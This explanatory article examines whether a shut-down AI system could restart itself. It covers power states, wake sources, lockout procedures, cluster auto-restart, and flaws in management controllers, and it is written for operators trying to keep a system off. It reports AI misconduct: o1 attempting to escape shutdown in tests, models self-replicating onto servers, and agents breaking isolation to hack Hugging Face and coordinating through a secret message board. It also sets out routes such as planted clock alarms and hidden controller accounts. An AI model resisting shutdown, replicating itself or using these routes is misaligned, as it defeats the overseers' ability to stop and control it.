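# Whether a powered-down AI system could restart itself, and the physical and cryptographic safeguards against it

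## What "off" and "restart itself" mean

An AI system is software running on computers, and a computer without electrical power carries out no instructions. A fully unpowered machine therefore cannot plan, send a message or turn itself on, however capable the software on its disks. But most machines that people call "off" still have power in some of their circuits. An ordinary shutdown leaves a computer in a state engineers call soft off, in which the processor has stopped but the parts that can start it again still have power. A copy of the model may also exist on another machine that nobody has shut down.

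### Machine, model and copy

People use "the AI" to refer to several things that can be separated. The weights are the numbers that training produced, stored in files on a disk. Inference software loads those files and does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Many systems add a harness, a program that lets the model use tools and feeds the results back to it step after step. The industry calls a model in a harness an agent. The software runs on hardware, and a robot also has a body with motors that a control computer directs.

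In a September 2026 USA Today article, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can continue the activity by sending the same requests to another company's model, much as a play can continue with an understudy. A model is also a file that can be copied exactly, so a copy can run on another machine after the original machine is shut down.

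"Machine" here means a particular piece of hardware, and "model" means the weights, wherever they are. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a usable definition of "copy", counting a replica as complete when the weights, application code and runtime environment are in place on another machine. A stolen weight file in storage is not yet a running system, though anyone with suitable hardware can make it one.

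A language model cannot ordinarily produce such a copy unaided. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that it has no way to read its own weights, but an agent working in a console with file system access could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. Whether it can do this depends on the permissions people gave it while it was running.

Stopping a system also differs from keeping it stopped. If an operator cuts power to a server at noon, whether it is still off at midnight depends on the machine's settings, on any software elsewhere that restarts failed jobs, and on what the night shift does. Public debate is mostly about stopping. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress that Hall described in September 2026 in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend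 or shut down their products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a related distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. According to the paper, a shutdown ends the danger only if people notice the problem in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt those components without creating a worse hazard.

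### The four routes back

Since an unpowered machine does nothing, something else has to bring it back. There are four candidates.

One way a powered-down machine can start again is through a trigger set before the shutdown, such as an alarm in the machine's clock or a setting that starts the machine whenever mains power returns. If the AI system set the trigger, "restart itself" is a fair description, because its own earlier act causes the later start. If an administrator set the same alarm for nightly maintenance, the machine restarts automatically, but the AI system had no part in it. The remedy in both cases is to remove the trigger or the power it depends on.

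A component that stays on can also switch the machine back on. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that keeps running while the main processor is off and can switch the server on. The server then restarts itself in the sense that one part of it starts another, but the model has not restarted itself. The exception is if the AI system tampered with the controller earlier, which amounts to setting a trigger in advance.

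Another running system can trigger the restart. This could be cluster software that relaunches anything that has stopped, a different AI agent with permission to order a start, or a running copy of the same model. Only in the last case could one say that the model restarted itself, because the copy has identical weights, though the machine that was off contributed nothing. A model is not off while a copy of it is running, which is a more pressing problem for the person responsible for the shutdown.

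Finally, a person may press the button, either because someone persuaded them to or because they are a technician who found a server off and followed the usual procedure. In neither case does the system restart itself. Persuasion gets most of the attention in the literature. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, worries that AI systems may convince their overseers not to switch them off, and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, add that systems may deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown. Those arguments concern systems that are still running. After a shutdown, persuasion can come only from earlier messages or from other people, and routine is probably the more likely cause of an unwanted start.

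None of this settles whether an AI system would try to restart itself. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, OpenAI's o1 model attempted to escape an apparently imminent shutdown. It did so in a small percentage of runs, where the testers had strongly prompted it to pursue its goal at all costs, and Apollo did not claim that o1 could have succeeded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the formal cases for expecting resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The dispute matters less for keeping a machine off than one might expect, because a maintenance alarm, a restart policy or a conscientious technician can bring a system back even if the AI has no motive to restart. It does affect how much effort to spend looking for deliberate tampering.

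### From power to a running model

When power reaches the processor, the machine first runs firmware stored in a chip on the board. The firmware sets up memory and devices and loads a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. The operating system then starts its services, which on an AI server include the inference software. This software reads the model's weights from disk into the memory of the processors that will run them, and only then can the model produce output.

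The model therefore starts last. Any check in the earlier stages runs while the weights are still an inert file, so the model can interfere with it only beforehand, by changing something that those stages will run.

Those checks use cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A machine that stores the expected hash of its start-up software can therefore detect any change to that software.

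A digital signature shows who approved a file or message. The signer keeps a private key *sk* secret and can share a public key *pk* with anyone. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from that private key and *m* is unchanged. A machine needs only the public key to check an approval, so an AI system that had read every byte on the machine's disks still could not forge one.

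A digital signature doesn't expire on its own, however. An approval to start server 12, signed in March, would still verify in June, so anyone who kept a copy could reuse it. A nonce, a number used once, prevents this. For each start, the machine generates a fresh random number *n*, and the approver signs *n* together with the machine's identity and the hash of the software. The machine continues starting up only if the signature verifies and *n* is the number it just issued. If *n* is 128 bits long, the chance that a given old approval contains the new number is 1 in 2^128. The scheme fails if the random number generator returns to the same state after every power cut, because the machine would then reissue old numbers and accept old approvals. It also fails if someone can alter the code that checks approvals.

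### Who can act, and when

An attempt to restart a system happens either before the shutdown or while the machine is off, and it requires either software privileges or physical access to the hardware.

| When | Software privileges | Hands on the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Before shutdown | The AI system sets an alarm, changes start-up settings or firmware, schedules a job on another machine, copies its weights elsewhere, or writes to staff | A human or robotic helper adds a device or swaps a part |
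| While off | The AI system can do nothing; another running system can send a start order to any component that still has power | Someone presses the button, reconnects the supply, moves the disks to another computer, or attacks a chip in a laboratory |

A powered-down AI system with no helper and no running copy can rely only on what it was able to do through software before the shutdown. An investigator can therefore limit the search to the accounts, machines and people the system could reach before it lost power.

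The table also helps in reading security research, much of which assumes a different opponent. Designers of secure chips worry about a thief who can take the device to a laboratory, open the chip's package, disturb its supply voltage and measure it for weeks to extract a key. An unpowered AI system is not computing and has no hands or instruments, so a flaw that requires a laboratory adds almost nothing to what it can do. Flaws that can be exploited from an administrator's account on a running machine matter a great deal, because the AI system may have held such an account until it was shut down.

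A helper can act for a powered-down system. A bribed or sincerely convinced employee can carry a chip to a laboratory, and so, in principle, can a robot controlled by a running copy of the AI. Theft is also a problem even if the AI had no part in it, because someone who steals the disks and runs the weights at home has started the system without permission.

### Whether one can "just unplug it"

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says the difficulty of shutting down AI depends on scale. He told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", such as pulling a plug or blocking internet access. Hall quotes him as saying that doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do".

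Vermeer gave his reasons for the second answer in an earlier paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He set aside local measures such as cutting power to data centres and examined what could work against an AI that had already spread around the world. He considered damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations in space, shutting down the whole internet, and using special-purpose AI to hunt the rogue system. He judged none of them likely to be reliable. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside.

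*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) specifies that an emergency shutdown of a data centre must disconnect both its primary and backup power supplies. It also notes that operators can unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest running, which spares other users of the site. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that neither US federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. This is consistent with Vermeer's "trivially easy", which describes the task for someone already at the plug.

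*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while AI systems stay inside data centres, but much more difficult once a system has spread across personal computers. Shutting it down then means finding and disabling every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which openly available models installed working copies of themselves on vulnerable servers, and those copies did the same.

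Sources disagree about how long copies could stay hidden. Hintze expects a current large model to be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because storing and running it takes so much computing, though he says better hardware and algorithms may change this. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. This is conjecture about systems more capable than those tested. But size is already less of an obstacle than it sounds. The smallest model that copied itself in the tests has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a laptop's disk. An owner might still notice the model running, because it needs a powerful graphics card to run at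 a useful speed.

A harness does nothing without a model to call, so the companies that serve models can disable it by closing its accounts. Nguyen's claim that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because a harness is 20 or 30 lines of code and can be anywhere, therefore seems too strong. But closing accounts may not work if an agent holds accounts and credentials that no human knows about, a possibility that Colgan and colleagues identify.

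Operators may also be unwilling to shut a system down. Shutting down a data centre interrupts service to every customer in it, and Vermeer doubts that operators would find this rational unless they were liable for the damage caused by waiting. Delay matters because, in a caveat that applies to their whole analysis, Colgan and colleagues say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. For a system in a known building, the first step is therefore to establish whether the weights ever left the building, because if they did, nothing done to the original machine will keep the model off.

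## Cutting the power so that the machine cannot wake

An operator who knows which machines hold the weights then needs to leave each one in a state from which nothing can start it. An ordinary shutdown does not do this. The Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), the standard that operating systems and PC hardware use to manage power, defines two kinds of off, and only one rules out a wake-up.

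### Soft off and mechanical off

The ACPI standard numbers a machine's overall states from G0, working, to G3, mechanical off. An ordinary shutdown puts the machine in G2, soft off, which engineers usually call S5. The machine loses the contents of its memory, but some circuits may keep standby power. For that reason, *Waking and Sleeping*, the UEFI Forum's chapter of the standard, warns that a machine in soft off is not safe to take apart. Pressing the power button or starting the machine remotely returns it to the working state.

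No wake event is possible when a machine is in mechanical off. The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification* defines this as the state in which the power plug is out and only the real-time clock still runs, from its own battery. Any loss of power, accidental or deliberate, puts the machine in this state. Intel's *PCH and System Power States* describes the same state for the company's 700-series desktop chipset, the chip on the main board that controls power to the other parts.

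Software cannot put a computer into mechanical off. Intel's *Sleep States* describes that state as a complete loss of power, so the power has to be cut from outside the computer. An AI system with full control of the computer, or an administrator typing commands into it, can shut it down only as far as soft off.

The power button doesn't put the machine into mechanical off either. A short press on a running machine is a request, which the operating system handles according to its settings. Holding the button for more than four seconds triggers a power button override, and the hardware forces the machine into soft off whatever the software is doing. Intel's *ACPI* gives the time as six seconds for one Intel board. An override is useful if the operating system has hung or someone has tampered with it. But the standby circuits stay live, and the next short press starts the machine again.

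Hibernation, or S4, cuts power to nearly the same circuits as soft off, but the operating system first saves the contents of memory to disk. A hibernated machine therefore resumes with an AI agent's unfinished task still in memory, whereas after soft off the agent's software has to start afresh. Intel (2026) notes in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors that the two states look alike from outside but may have different wake events.

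### What can wake a machine from soft off

A machine leaves soft off when a wake event reaches the chipset. Intel lists the events that the 700-series chipset accepts under different conditions. "Deep soft off" is an optional state with less standby power.

| Wake source | Soft off | Deep soft off | After a power loss | After holding the power button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
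| Clock alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network wake signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion-card wake signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Management-bus wake message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Management engine wake | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The clock alarm is the simplest trigger for software to leave behind. Intel allows for a wake-up as much as a month ahead, so a machine that has been off for a week may still have an alarm pending. Under the ACPI standard, the operating system disables the alarm's wake function before it enters soft off, but ordinary tools do not always follow the standard. Brownell and Walle's *rtcwake* (2023), a Linux utility, can set an alarm and then power the machine off, which its manual describes as "Not officially supported by ACPI, but it usually works". The utility can also display and disable an existing alarm.

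Wake-on-LAN is a standard for switching on a computer with a network message. After shutdown, the network adapter keeps standby power and checks incoming traffic for a "magic packet" that contains the adapter's own hardware address. When one arrives, the adapter raises the wake signal and the machine starts. Any user of the running machine can look up that address, so an agent could have passed it to another system before the shutdown. According to Dell's *What is Wake-on-LAN*, the adapter can still receive the message if the lights on the network socket stay on after shutdown. Both the firmware menu and the operating system's network driver have a Wake-on-LAN setting, and Dell notes that on Windows 10 the driver's setting can override the firmware's.

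Expansion cards, such as an added network card, share a wake signal that a chipset setting can disable. Two other wake sources have no such setting, and Intel lists them as always enabled. One is a message over the management bus, a slow connection between chips on the board, which lets another chip wake the machine with a one-byte command. The other is the management engine, a small processor inside the chipset that runs its own firmware. Switching off every option in the firmware menu therefore still leaves two ways to start the machine besides the power button.

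Holding down the power button triggers an override, after which the chipset accepts only a shorter list of wake events. This blocks the clock alarm but not the network signal. The same list applies after the processor overheats and after certain power-downs forced by the management engine. Intel gives no reason for its choice of events, but in most of these cases the machine went down because something was wrong. A timer could restart it into the same fault with nobody watching, while a network or management message more often means that an administrator has decided to try again. The list is therefore sensible for recovering from faults but poorly suited to keeping an AI system off, because the remaining wake sources are the ones another running system can use. However, a network card in an expansion slot normally uses the expansion-card signal, which the override blocks.

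Deep soft off closes some of these routes by removing power from most of the chipset's standby circuits. A management-bus message or the management engine can then no longer wake the machine. The chipset would still respond to a wake signal from the network adapter, but a similar setting on Dell machines, Deep Sleep, turns the adapter off so that it cannot send one. The clock alarm can still wake the machine. Firmware also determines whether the conditions for entering deep soft off are met, so the setting offers little protection to an operator who distrusts the firmware.

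All of this describes one family of desktop chipsets. Intel keeps the same general scheme in its Core Series 3 processors, but the list of wake sources for a particular machine has to come from its manual. The board with the six-second button, for instance, can also wake for Wi-Fi, USB devices and a control signal from an attached television. The television's signal has the same effect as pressing the power button.

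### When the mains come back

Mechanical off lasts only until power returns. One chipset bit, the misleadingly named AFTERG3_EN, then determines whether the machine starts (0) or stays in soft off (1). According to Intel, the outcome is the same whether the machine was running or already in soft off when the power failed. If the bit is 0, a computer shut down properly on Friday will start by itself when power returns after a cut on Saturday.

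Suppose an agent with administrator rights sets the clock alarm for 03:00 on Sunday. An operator who doesn't know about the alarm shuts the machine down on Friday evening, cuts its mains supply at 10:00 on Saturday and restores it at 14:00.

- **AFTERG3_EN at 0:** The machine starts at 14:00 on Saturday, as soon as the mains return. The alarm has nothing to do with it.
- **AFTERG3_EN at 1:** The machine enters soft off at 14:00 and appears to be safely off. But the bit that enables the alarm draws its power from the clock battery, so it has survived the four hours without mains. At 03:00 on Sunday the alarm wakes the machine.

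An alarm due at noon on Saturday, during the outage, would have had no immediate effect, because the chipset clears its record of a triggered alarm when it loses all other power. But the clock's basic alarm specifies only a time of day, so unless the agent had also set a date, it would come due again at noon on Sunday.

Holding the power button on Friday might not have kept the machine off. Intel lists the clock alarm as blocked after this kind of override and available after a power loss, but doesn't say what happens when a power loss follows an override. An operator should assume that the alarm works again in that case.

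Clearing the alarm would have prevented the Sunday start. Intel's *System Power Supplies, Planes, and Signals* describes a reset signal that returns the battery-powered registers to their default values. Some boards connect this signal to a jumper, a small removable link between two pins, and Intel restricts its use to mechanical off. The reset also affects other settings, so the operator should check afterwards what the machine will do when power returns. It's also worth recording the alarm before erasing it, because an alarm that no administrator set is evidence of tampering.

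### Isolating and locking the supply

Factories have a similar problem when a worker has to reach into a machine that a colleague could switch on. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1989, requires employers to cut a machine off from its energy sources before maintenance and secure it in that condition. Lockout means putting a lock on the switch or valve, and tagout means attaching a warning label. The rule is meant to prevent injuries and doesn't require anyone to lock out a computer because of its software, but the same steps would also work well for a computer.

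OSHA requires a device that physically prevents the transmission of energy, such as a manually operated circuit breaker or a disconnect switch. Push buttons, selector switches and other control devices do not count. By this standard, a computer in soft off is not isolated. A power strip that an administrator can switch over the network is a doubtful case, because a command can restore the power.

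Applied to a computer, the procedure has seven steps.

1. **List the wake sources and the power sources.** OSHA expects the person doing the lockout to know what energy the machine uses before turning it off. For a computer this means reading the board's manual, checking for an alarm, and counting every power cord, battery and backup supply. If the AI system had administrator rights, a report from the machine's own operating system may be false.

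2. **Shut the machine down and disable its wake sources in the firmware menu.** Set it to stay off after a power loss as well. Someone has to switch the machine on to reach this menu, and on the Dell machines that means pressing a key repeatedly during start-up. If the timing is wrong, Windows loads. Dell adds that some changes may not take effect until the machine has booted to the Windows desktop. An operator should therefore disconnect the network and the disks that hold the model first, and use a separate, clean disk if the machine has to boot. In an emergency this step can wait, since cutting the power comes first.

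3. **Remove the mains supply and the batteries.** Disconnect every cord. A laptop reaches mechanical off only when its main battery is out too. The clock battery cannot wake a machine in mechanical off, so it can stay.

4. **Lock the breaker in the off position.** OSHA requires the lock to identify the person who applied it. Where the machine has a plug, that person can instead unplug it and keep the plug under their exclusive control, an arrangement that OSHA accepts for maintenance work.

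5. **Discharge stored energy.** OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, an optional model for employers, includes capacitors, which hold electric charge after the supply has gone. In a computer they sit mainly in the power supply, and a technician should follow the manufacturer's instructions instead of opening the case to reach them.

6. **Try to start the machine.** OSHA's model procedure tells the worker to operate the normal controls and confirm that nothing happens. The worker then returns the controls to "off", because a switch left on would start the machine when power came back. A computer's push button doesn't carry this risk on Intel's chipset, which resets its record of a button press while the power is out. Sending the machine a Wake-on-LAN message is a sensible further test.

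7. **Measure that the machine draws no power.** Check for voltage at each point where a cord delivers power. In its lockout procedure for generator servicing, Keene State College has workers confirm that the tester works before they use it, since a broken tester shows no voltage on a live circuit.

The last two steps check different things. OSHAcademy, a training provider, reports that some companies call their whole programme "Lock, Tag, Try", but it advises testing components as well as attempting a restart. A failed restart is weak evidence that a machine cannot wake later. For example, when a laptop's battery is very low, Intel's chipset does not wake the machine even if someone presses the power button. It stores any wake event it receives meanwhile and starts the machine once the battery has recovered. A technician could press the button, see nothing happen, and leave behind a laptop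 that will start when someone plugs in the charger.

OSHA's rules about people address the risk that a conscientious technician will find a server off and switch it on. Employers must tell everyone who works in the area not to restart locked-out equipment. The person who applied a lock normally removes it. If that person is away, the employer may have someone else remove it under a documented procedure, after confirming the absence and trying to contact the person. When a group does the work, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox, and nobody can open the box until every lock is off. Three people responsible for an AI system could keep the key to its breaker in such a box, so that none of them could restore power alone.

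OSHA requires locks strong enough that removing them takes excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters. Such a lock prevents mistakes and casual interference, but a determined person with tools can get past it. Tags provide no physical restraint, and OSHA requires training on the false sense of security they can create. The rule is also written for jobs that end, after which the worker removes the lock. An AI system might have to stay off for months, through staff changes and building maintenance, so someone has to be responsible for the lock throughout and formally hand it over if they leave.

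### How an isolation fails

Software can undo the second step before the shutdown begins. An agent with an administrator's account can set a clock alarm or re-enable Wake-on-LAN through the network driver while the machine is running normally, without defeating any lock. Operators can correct such changes by checking the settings from the firmware menu and resetting the clock's registers. If the agent may have altered the firmware itself, the menu can no longer be trusted, and protecting those settings is a separate task. None of these changes has any effect while the machine is in mechanical off, but they matter once someone restores the supply, perhaps months later, when the people who knew about the risk may have moved on.

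Opening a data centre's main breaker does not cut power to the servers, because backup batteries and generators take over. Servers that were running keep running, and those in soft off still have live standby circuits. The simplest way to cut power to a single machine is to isolate it between the backup equipment and its own power sockets.

Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits so that one can fail without stopping the machine. Locking one breaker therefore leaves the server powered through the other supply. OSHA's rule requires workers to find and operate every device needed to isolate the machine. It exempts an employer from writing down the procedure only if, among other conditions, the machine has a single energy source that is easy to identify. A server with two feeds does not meet that condition, so whoever locks it out should have a written list of both. Power can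 also come through other cables. On the board with the television signal, Intel makes an exception to mechanical off for wake-up circuits powered by a battery or an external source, which is another reason to unplug peripherals and take a measurement.

The firmware setting for behaviour after a power loss can also cause an unexpected restart. Besides "on" and "off", many firmware menus offer "last state", which returns the machine to the state it was in when the power failed. With this setting, a server that is unplugged while running starts again when it is plugged back in, whereas one that was shut down first returns to soft off. Intel's single bit has the same effect whether the machine was running or shut down, so on these chipsets the firmware presumably implements "last state" by changing the bit each time the machine starts or stops. An abrupt power cut would then leave the bit set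 to start the machine. "Off" is the safer choice, particularly since an emergency may leave no time for an orderly shutdown.

### What each kind of off costs

Restarting a machine from mechanical off takes longer. It requires someone on site, the holder of each lock, and a full start-up, so a restart that would take a few minutes can take many hours if the site has no staff at night. The operator also loses remote maintenance. Dell recommends Wake-on-LAN to people who want to reach their files and programs from elsewhere while the computer saves power, but this doesn't work when the power is cut. A server's management controller loses power as well, so nobody can read its logs or update its firmware remotely. If the breaker feeds a whole rack, other users lose their machines too, unless the operator unplugs the one server and secures its plugs instead.

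Disabling the wake sources while leaving the machine plugged in is much more convenient than cutting the power. Anyone on site can start the machine with one press of the button, and remote administrators can keep using the management controller. But the machine is less certain to stay off, because that depends on a list of settings being complete, on software not having changed them, and on no signal coming from whatever controls the wake sources that are always enabled.

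Disabling the wake sources is reasonable for a machine that its owner only wants idle overnight, where an unwanted start would waste some electricity. Mechanical off with a locked supply is the better choice if the AI system held administrator rights or an unauthorised start could do serious harm. Disabling the wake sources is also worthwhile in that case, because those settings determine what the machine does just after someone restores the power. An operator who can't give up remote maintenance has to leave the management controller powered and restrict who can send it commands.

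## Starts ordered from elsewhere: management controllers, cluster software and other AI agents

A server's management controller, which stays on while the server is in soft off, has its own processor, memory, firmware and network address. Administrators use it to read temperatures, reinstall the operating system or switch the server on remotely. Anyone else who can log in, including another AI system, can do the same.

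### Switching a server on over the network

Most controllers accept commands through one or both of two standards. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 1998, uses short binary messages, while its 2015 successor, Redfish, uses ordinary web requests. To start a machine remotely with either, an administrator's program connects to the controller's address, logs in and sends a power-on command. The controller checks that the account has the necessary rights, then signals the main board much as the power button would. An AI agent that can run commands and has a valid password could easily do the same, because sending a Redfish command takes no more skill than calling any other web service.

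The IPMI 2.0 login process also has a design weakness. The controller sends a value derived from the password before the other side has proved its identity, and an attacker can use that value to test password guesses. A firmware update can't fix this without departing from the standard, so operators either choose long random passwords or disable IPMI and keep Redfish.

Many servers also have an internal connection between the main operating system and the controller. On many of them, an operating system administrator can use this connection to create a controller account without knowing any controller password. Before a shutdown, an AI agent with administrator rights could create an account this way for another system to use. The controller keeps its accounts in its own storage, so wiping the server's disks doesn't remove them.

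After a complete power cut, the controller starts first while the server waits. On many servers, the controller also stores the setting for what the server does when power returns. An operator who has chosen "off" in the firmware menu should check that the controller shows the same setting, since anyone with sufficient rights on the controller can change it remotely.

A networked power strip can start a server without anyone logging in to the server's management controller. The strip has a switch for each outlet and a small computer powered from the strip's own supply cable. If the strip feeds all of a server's power supplies, switching off those outlets puts the server into mechanical off. But a command can switch them on again, and a server set to start when power returns will then boot. Some strips can do this without a command. They check at intervals whether a machine answers on the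 network, and if it doesn't, they cut its power for a few seconds and restore it. This is useful when a machine has crashed, but it can also restart one that was shut down deliberately, because the strip detects only that the machine isn't answering.

### Software that replaces whatever has stopped

Companies that run AI services expect machines to fail, so they use software that repairs the service automatically. Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager, is a common choice. Administrators give it a declared state, a description of what should be running, such as "two copies of the model server". Kubernetes repeatedly compares this with what is actually running and starts any missing copies, regardless of why they stopped.

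Suppose a company sets its cluster software to run two copies of a model server. The copies run on machines A and B, machine C is spare, and all three can read the weights from shared storage. An operator wants to stop the copy on machine A but leaves that setting at two.

- **14:00:** She kills the model server's process on machine A. The Kubernetes program on that machine restarts it within seconds.
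- **14:05:** She deletes the whole pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs each copy. Kubernetes now finds one copy where the declared state requires two, and it creates a new pod.
- **14:10:** She unplugs machine A, whose regular status reports stop. With the default settings, Kubernetes marks the machine as unreachable within about a minute and waits another five minutes in case it recovers.
- **14:16:** Kubernetes creates a replacement pod on machine C, which loads the weights and begins to answer requests.

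Machine A is in mechanical off and will stay there, but the service is again running its full number of copies. If the operator had set the declared count to zero at 14:00, Kubernetes would have shut down both copies and started no others.

Even a count of zero may not last, because many companies keep the declared state in a version-controlled repository and use another program, such as Argo CD, to copy it into the cluster. If that program's self-repair setting is on, it reverses a change made directly in the cluster and restores the old count, so the operator has to change the repository. Kubernetes also has no control over programs that a machine's own operating system starts at boot. An agent with administrator rights on machine A could have set the model server to start this way, and the server would then run the next time the machine started, whatever the cluster's declared state.

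Cloud services similarly let a customer rent a group of virtual machines and set how many should be running, and the provider replaces any that fail. If a machine in such a group is stopped on Amazon's service, the service normally treats it as unhealthy and replaces it. The customer cannot physically cut the power and relies on the provider to carry out the order to stop.

Some cluster software can also switch on physical machines. Ironic, the part of the OpenStack cloud software that manages physical servers, records whether each machine should be on. By default, if a periodic check finds a machine in the wrong state, Ironic orders the management controller to correct it. Slurm, a job scheduler common on research clusters, can power down idle machines and start them again when someone submits a job. Neither program can affect a machine in mechanical off, but both may act soon after someone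 restores power. This is another reason to correct their records while the lock is still on.

An AI agent can give the same orders if someone has granted it the permissions. A company might assign an agent to keep its services available and let it restart whatever fails. Unless instructed otherwise, the agent would treat the deliberate shutdown of a model server as an outage and restart the server, as a night-shift technician might. It would not need any allegiance to the stopped system to do this.

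### Known flaws in management controllers

These routes all use valid accounts, but a flaw in the controller's firmware can let in someone who has none. The most serious recent example is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC SPx, controller firmware that AMI supplies to several server makers. The official record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass*, classifies it as authentication bypass by spoofing. An attacker who could reach the controller's Redfish service needed no account or password to make the controller accept a request as if it came from an authorised user.

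GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, places the flaw in the Redfish Host Interface, which serves software running on the server. An AI agent on an affected server might therefore have been able to take over the controller from inside before the shutdown. Attackers could also exploit the flaw over the network. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* quotes the security company Eclypsium saying that an attacker could remotely control the server, tamper with its firmware or permanently disable components.

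AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025. According to GCVE, the flaw affects version 12 of the firmware before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attack, and that it could give them total control. CISA then added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, though the listing does not show how many attacks took place. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 16 July 2025 as the deadline for action.

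A fix from AMI doesn't protect a server until the server's manufacturer has adapted it and the owner has installed it. According to an article on GIXtools, apparently reposted from the trade press, manufacturers were slow to adapt the fix. An operator therefore has to check the firmware version on each controller. Installing the fix doesn't remove an account that an intruder has already created.

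Controllers from Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, check a new firmware image before installing it. In January 2025 the company fixed a flaw that let an altered image pass this check. In September 2025 Binarly, a firmware security company, reported that attackers could get around that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and that a second flaw (CVE-2025-6198) defeated the check on boards with a hardware root of trust. Exploiting either flaw required administrator access to the controller. Supermicro issued new firmware for the affected boards.

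The Supermicro flaws are less urgent than AMI's because exploiting them requires administrator access, but their effects could last longer. Someone with that access can already switch the server on, and installing altered firmware could let them keep that ability even after the owner changes every password, because the firmware would control which passwords work. If an AI system may have had administrator access to a vulnerable controller, the system's operator shouldn't rely on the controller's settings or on its reports that the server is off.

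### Whether present AI systems could use these routes

An agent needs very little ability to order a start if it has a valid account. Otherwise it must first gain access, and the evidence on that comes from self-replication tests and from incidents in 2026.

*RepliBench* describes the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests for self-replication. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting them to run on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers while avoiding human control. Its 20 evaluations test these abilities separately. In one, an agent has to deploy a copy of itself across a network of machines, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

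When AISI first reported results, the best of seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level on nine of the 20. Models were good at renting computers through providers' websites, which amounts to ordering a start on someone else's hardware. They failed completely at a simulated identity check and had trouble setting up agents that would keep running.

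Success rates rose quickly on the 11 of 20 evaluations for which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence undetected. A model that fails at a necessary component probably can't replicate, but passing every component separately doesn't show that it can. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that AISI saw no evidence at that time of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

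Those results are more than a year old. The US organisation Palisade Research combined the steps in its 2026 tests, in which models copied themselves onto vulnerable servers. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These two models installed a copy of Qwen, an openly available model from Alibaba, because their own weights are not public. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one run, it spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

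The researchers planted security flaws in the target computers and told the models to replicate, so the rates don't predict success against a well-defended network. But a management controller with unpatched firmware and a reachable address is poorly defended. CISA judged that attackers can automate exploitation of the AMI flaw, which suggests that it takes little improvisation. A current agent could probably take over such a controller.

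In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood examined how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack.

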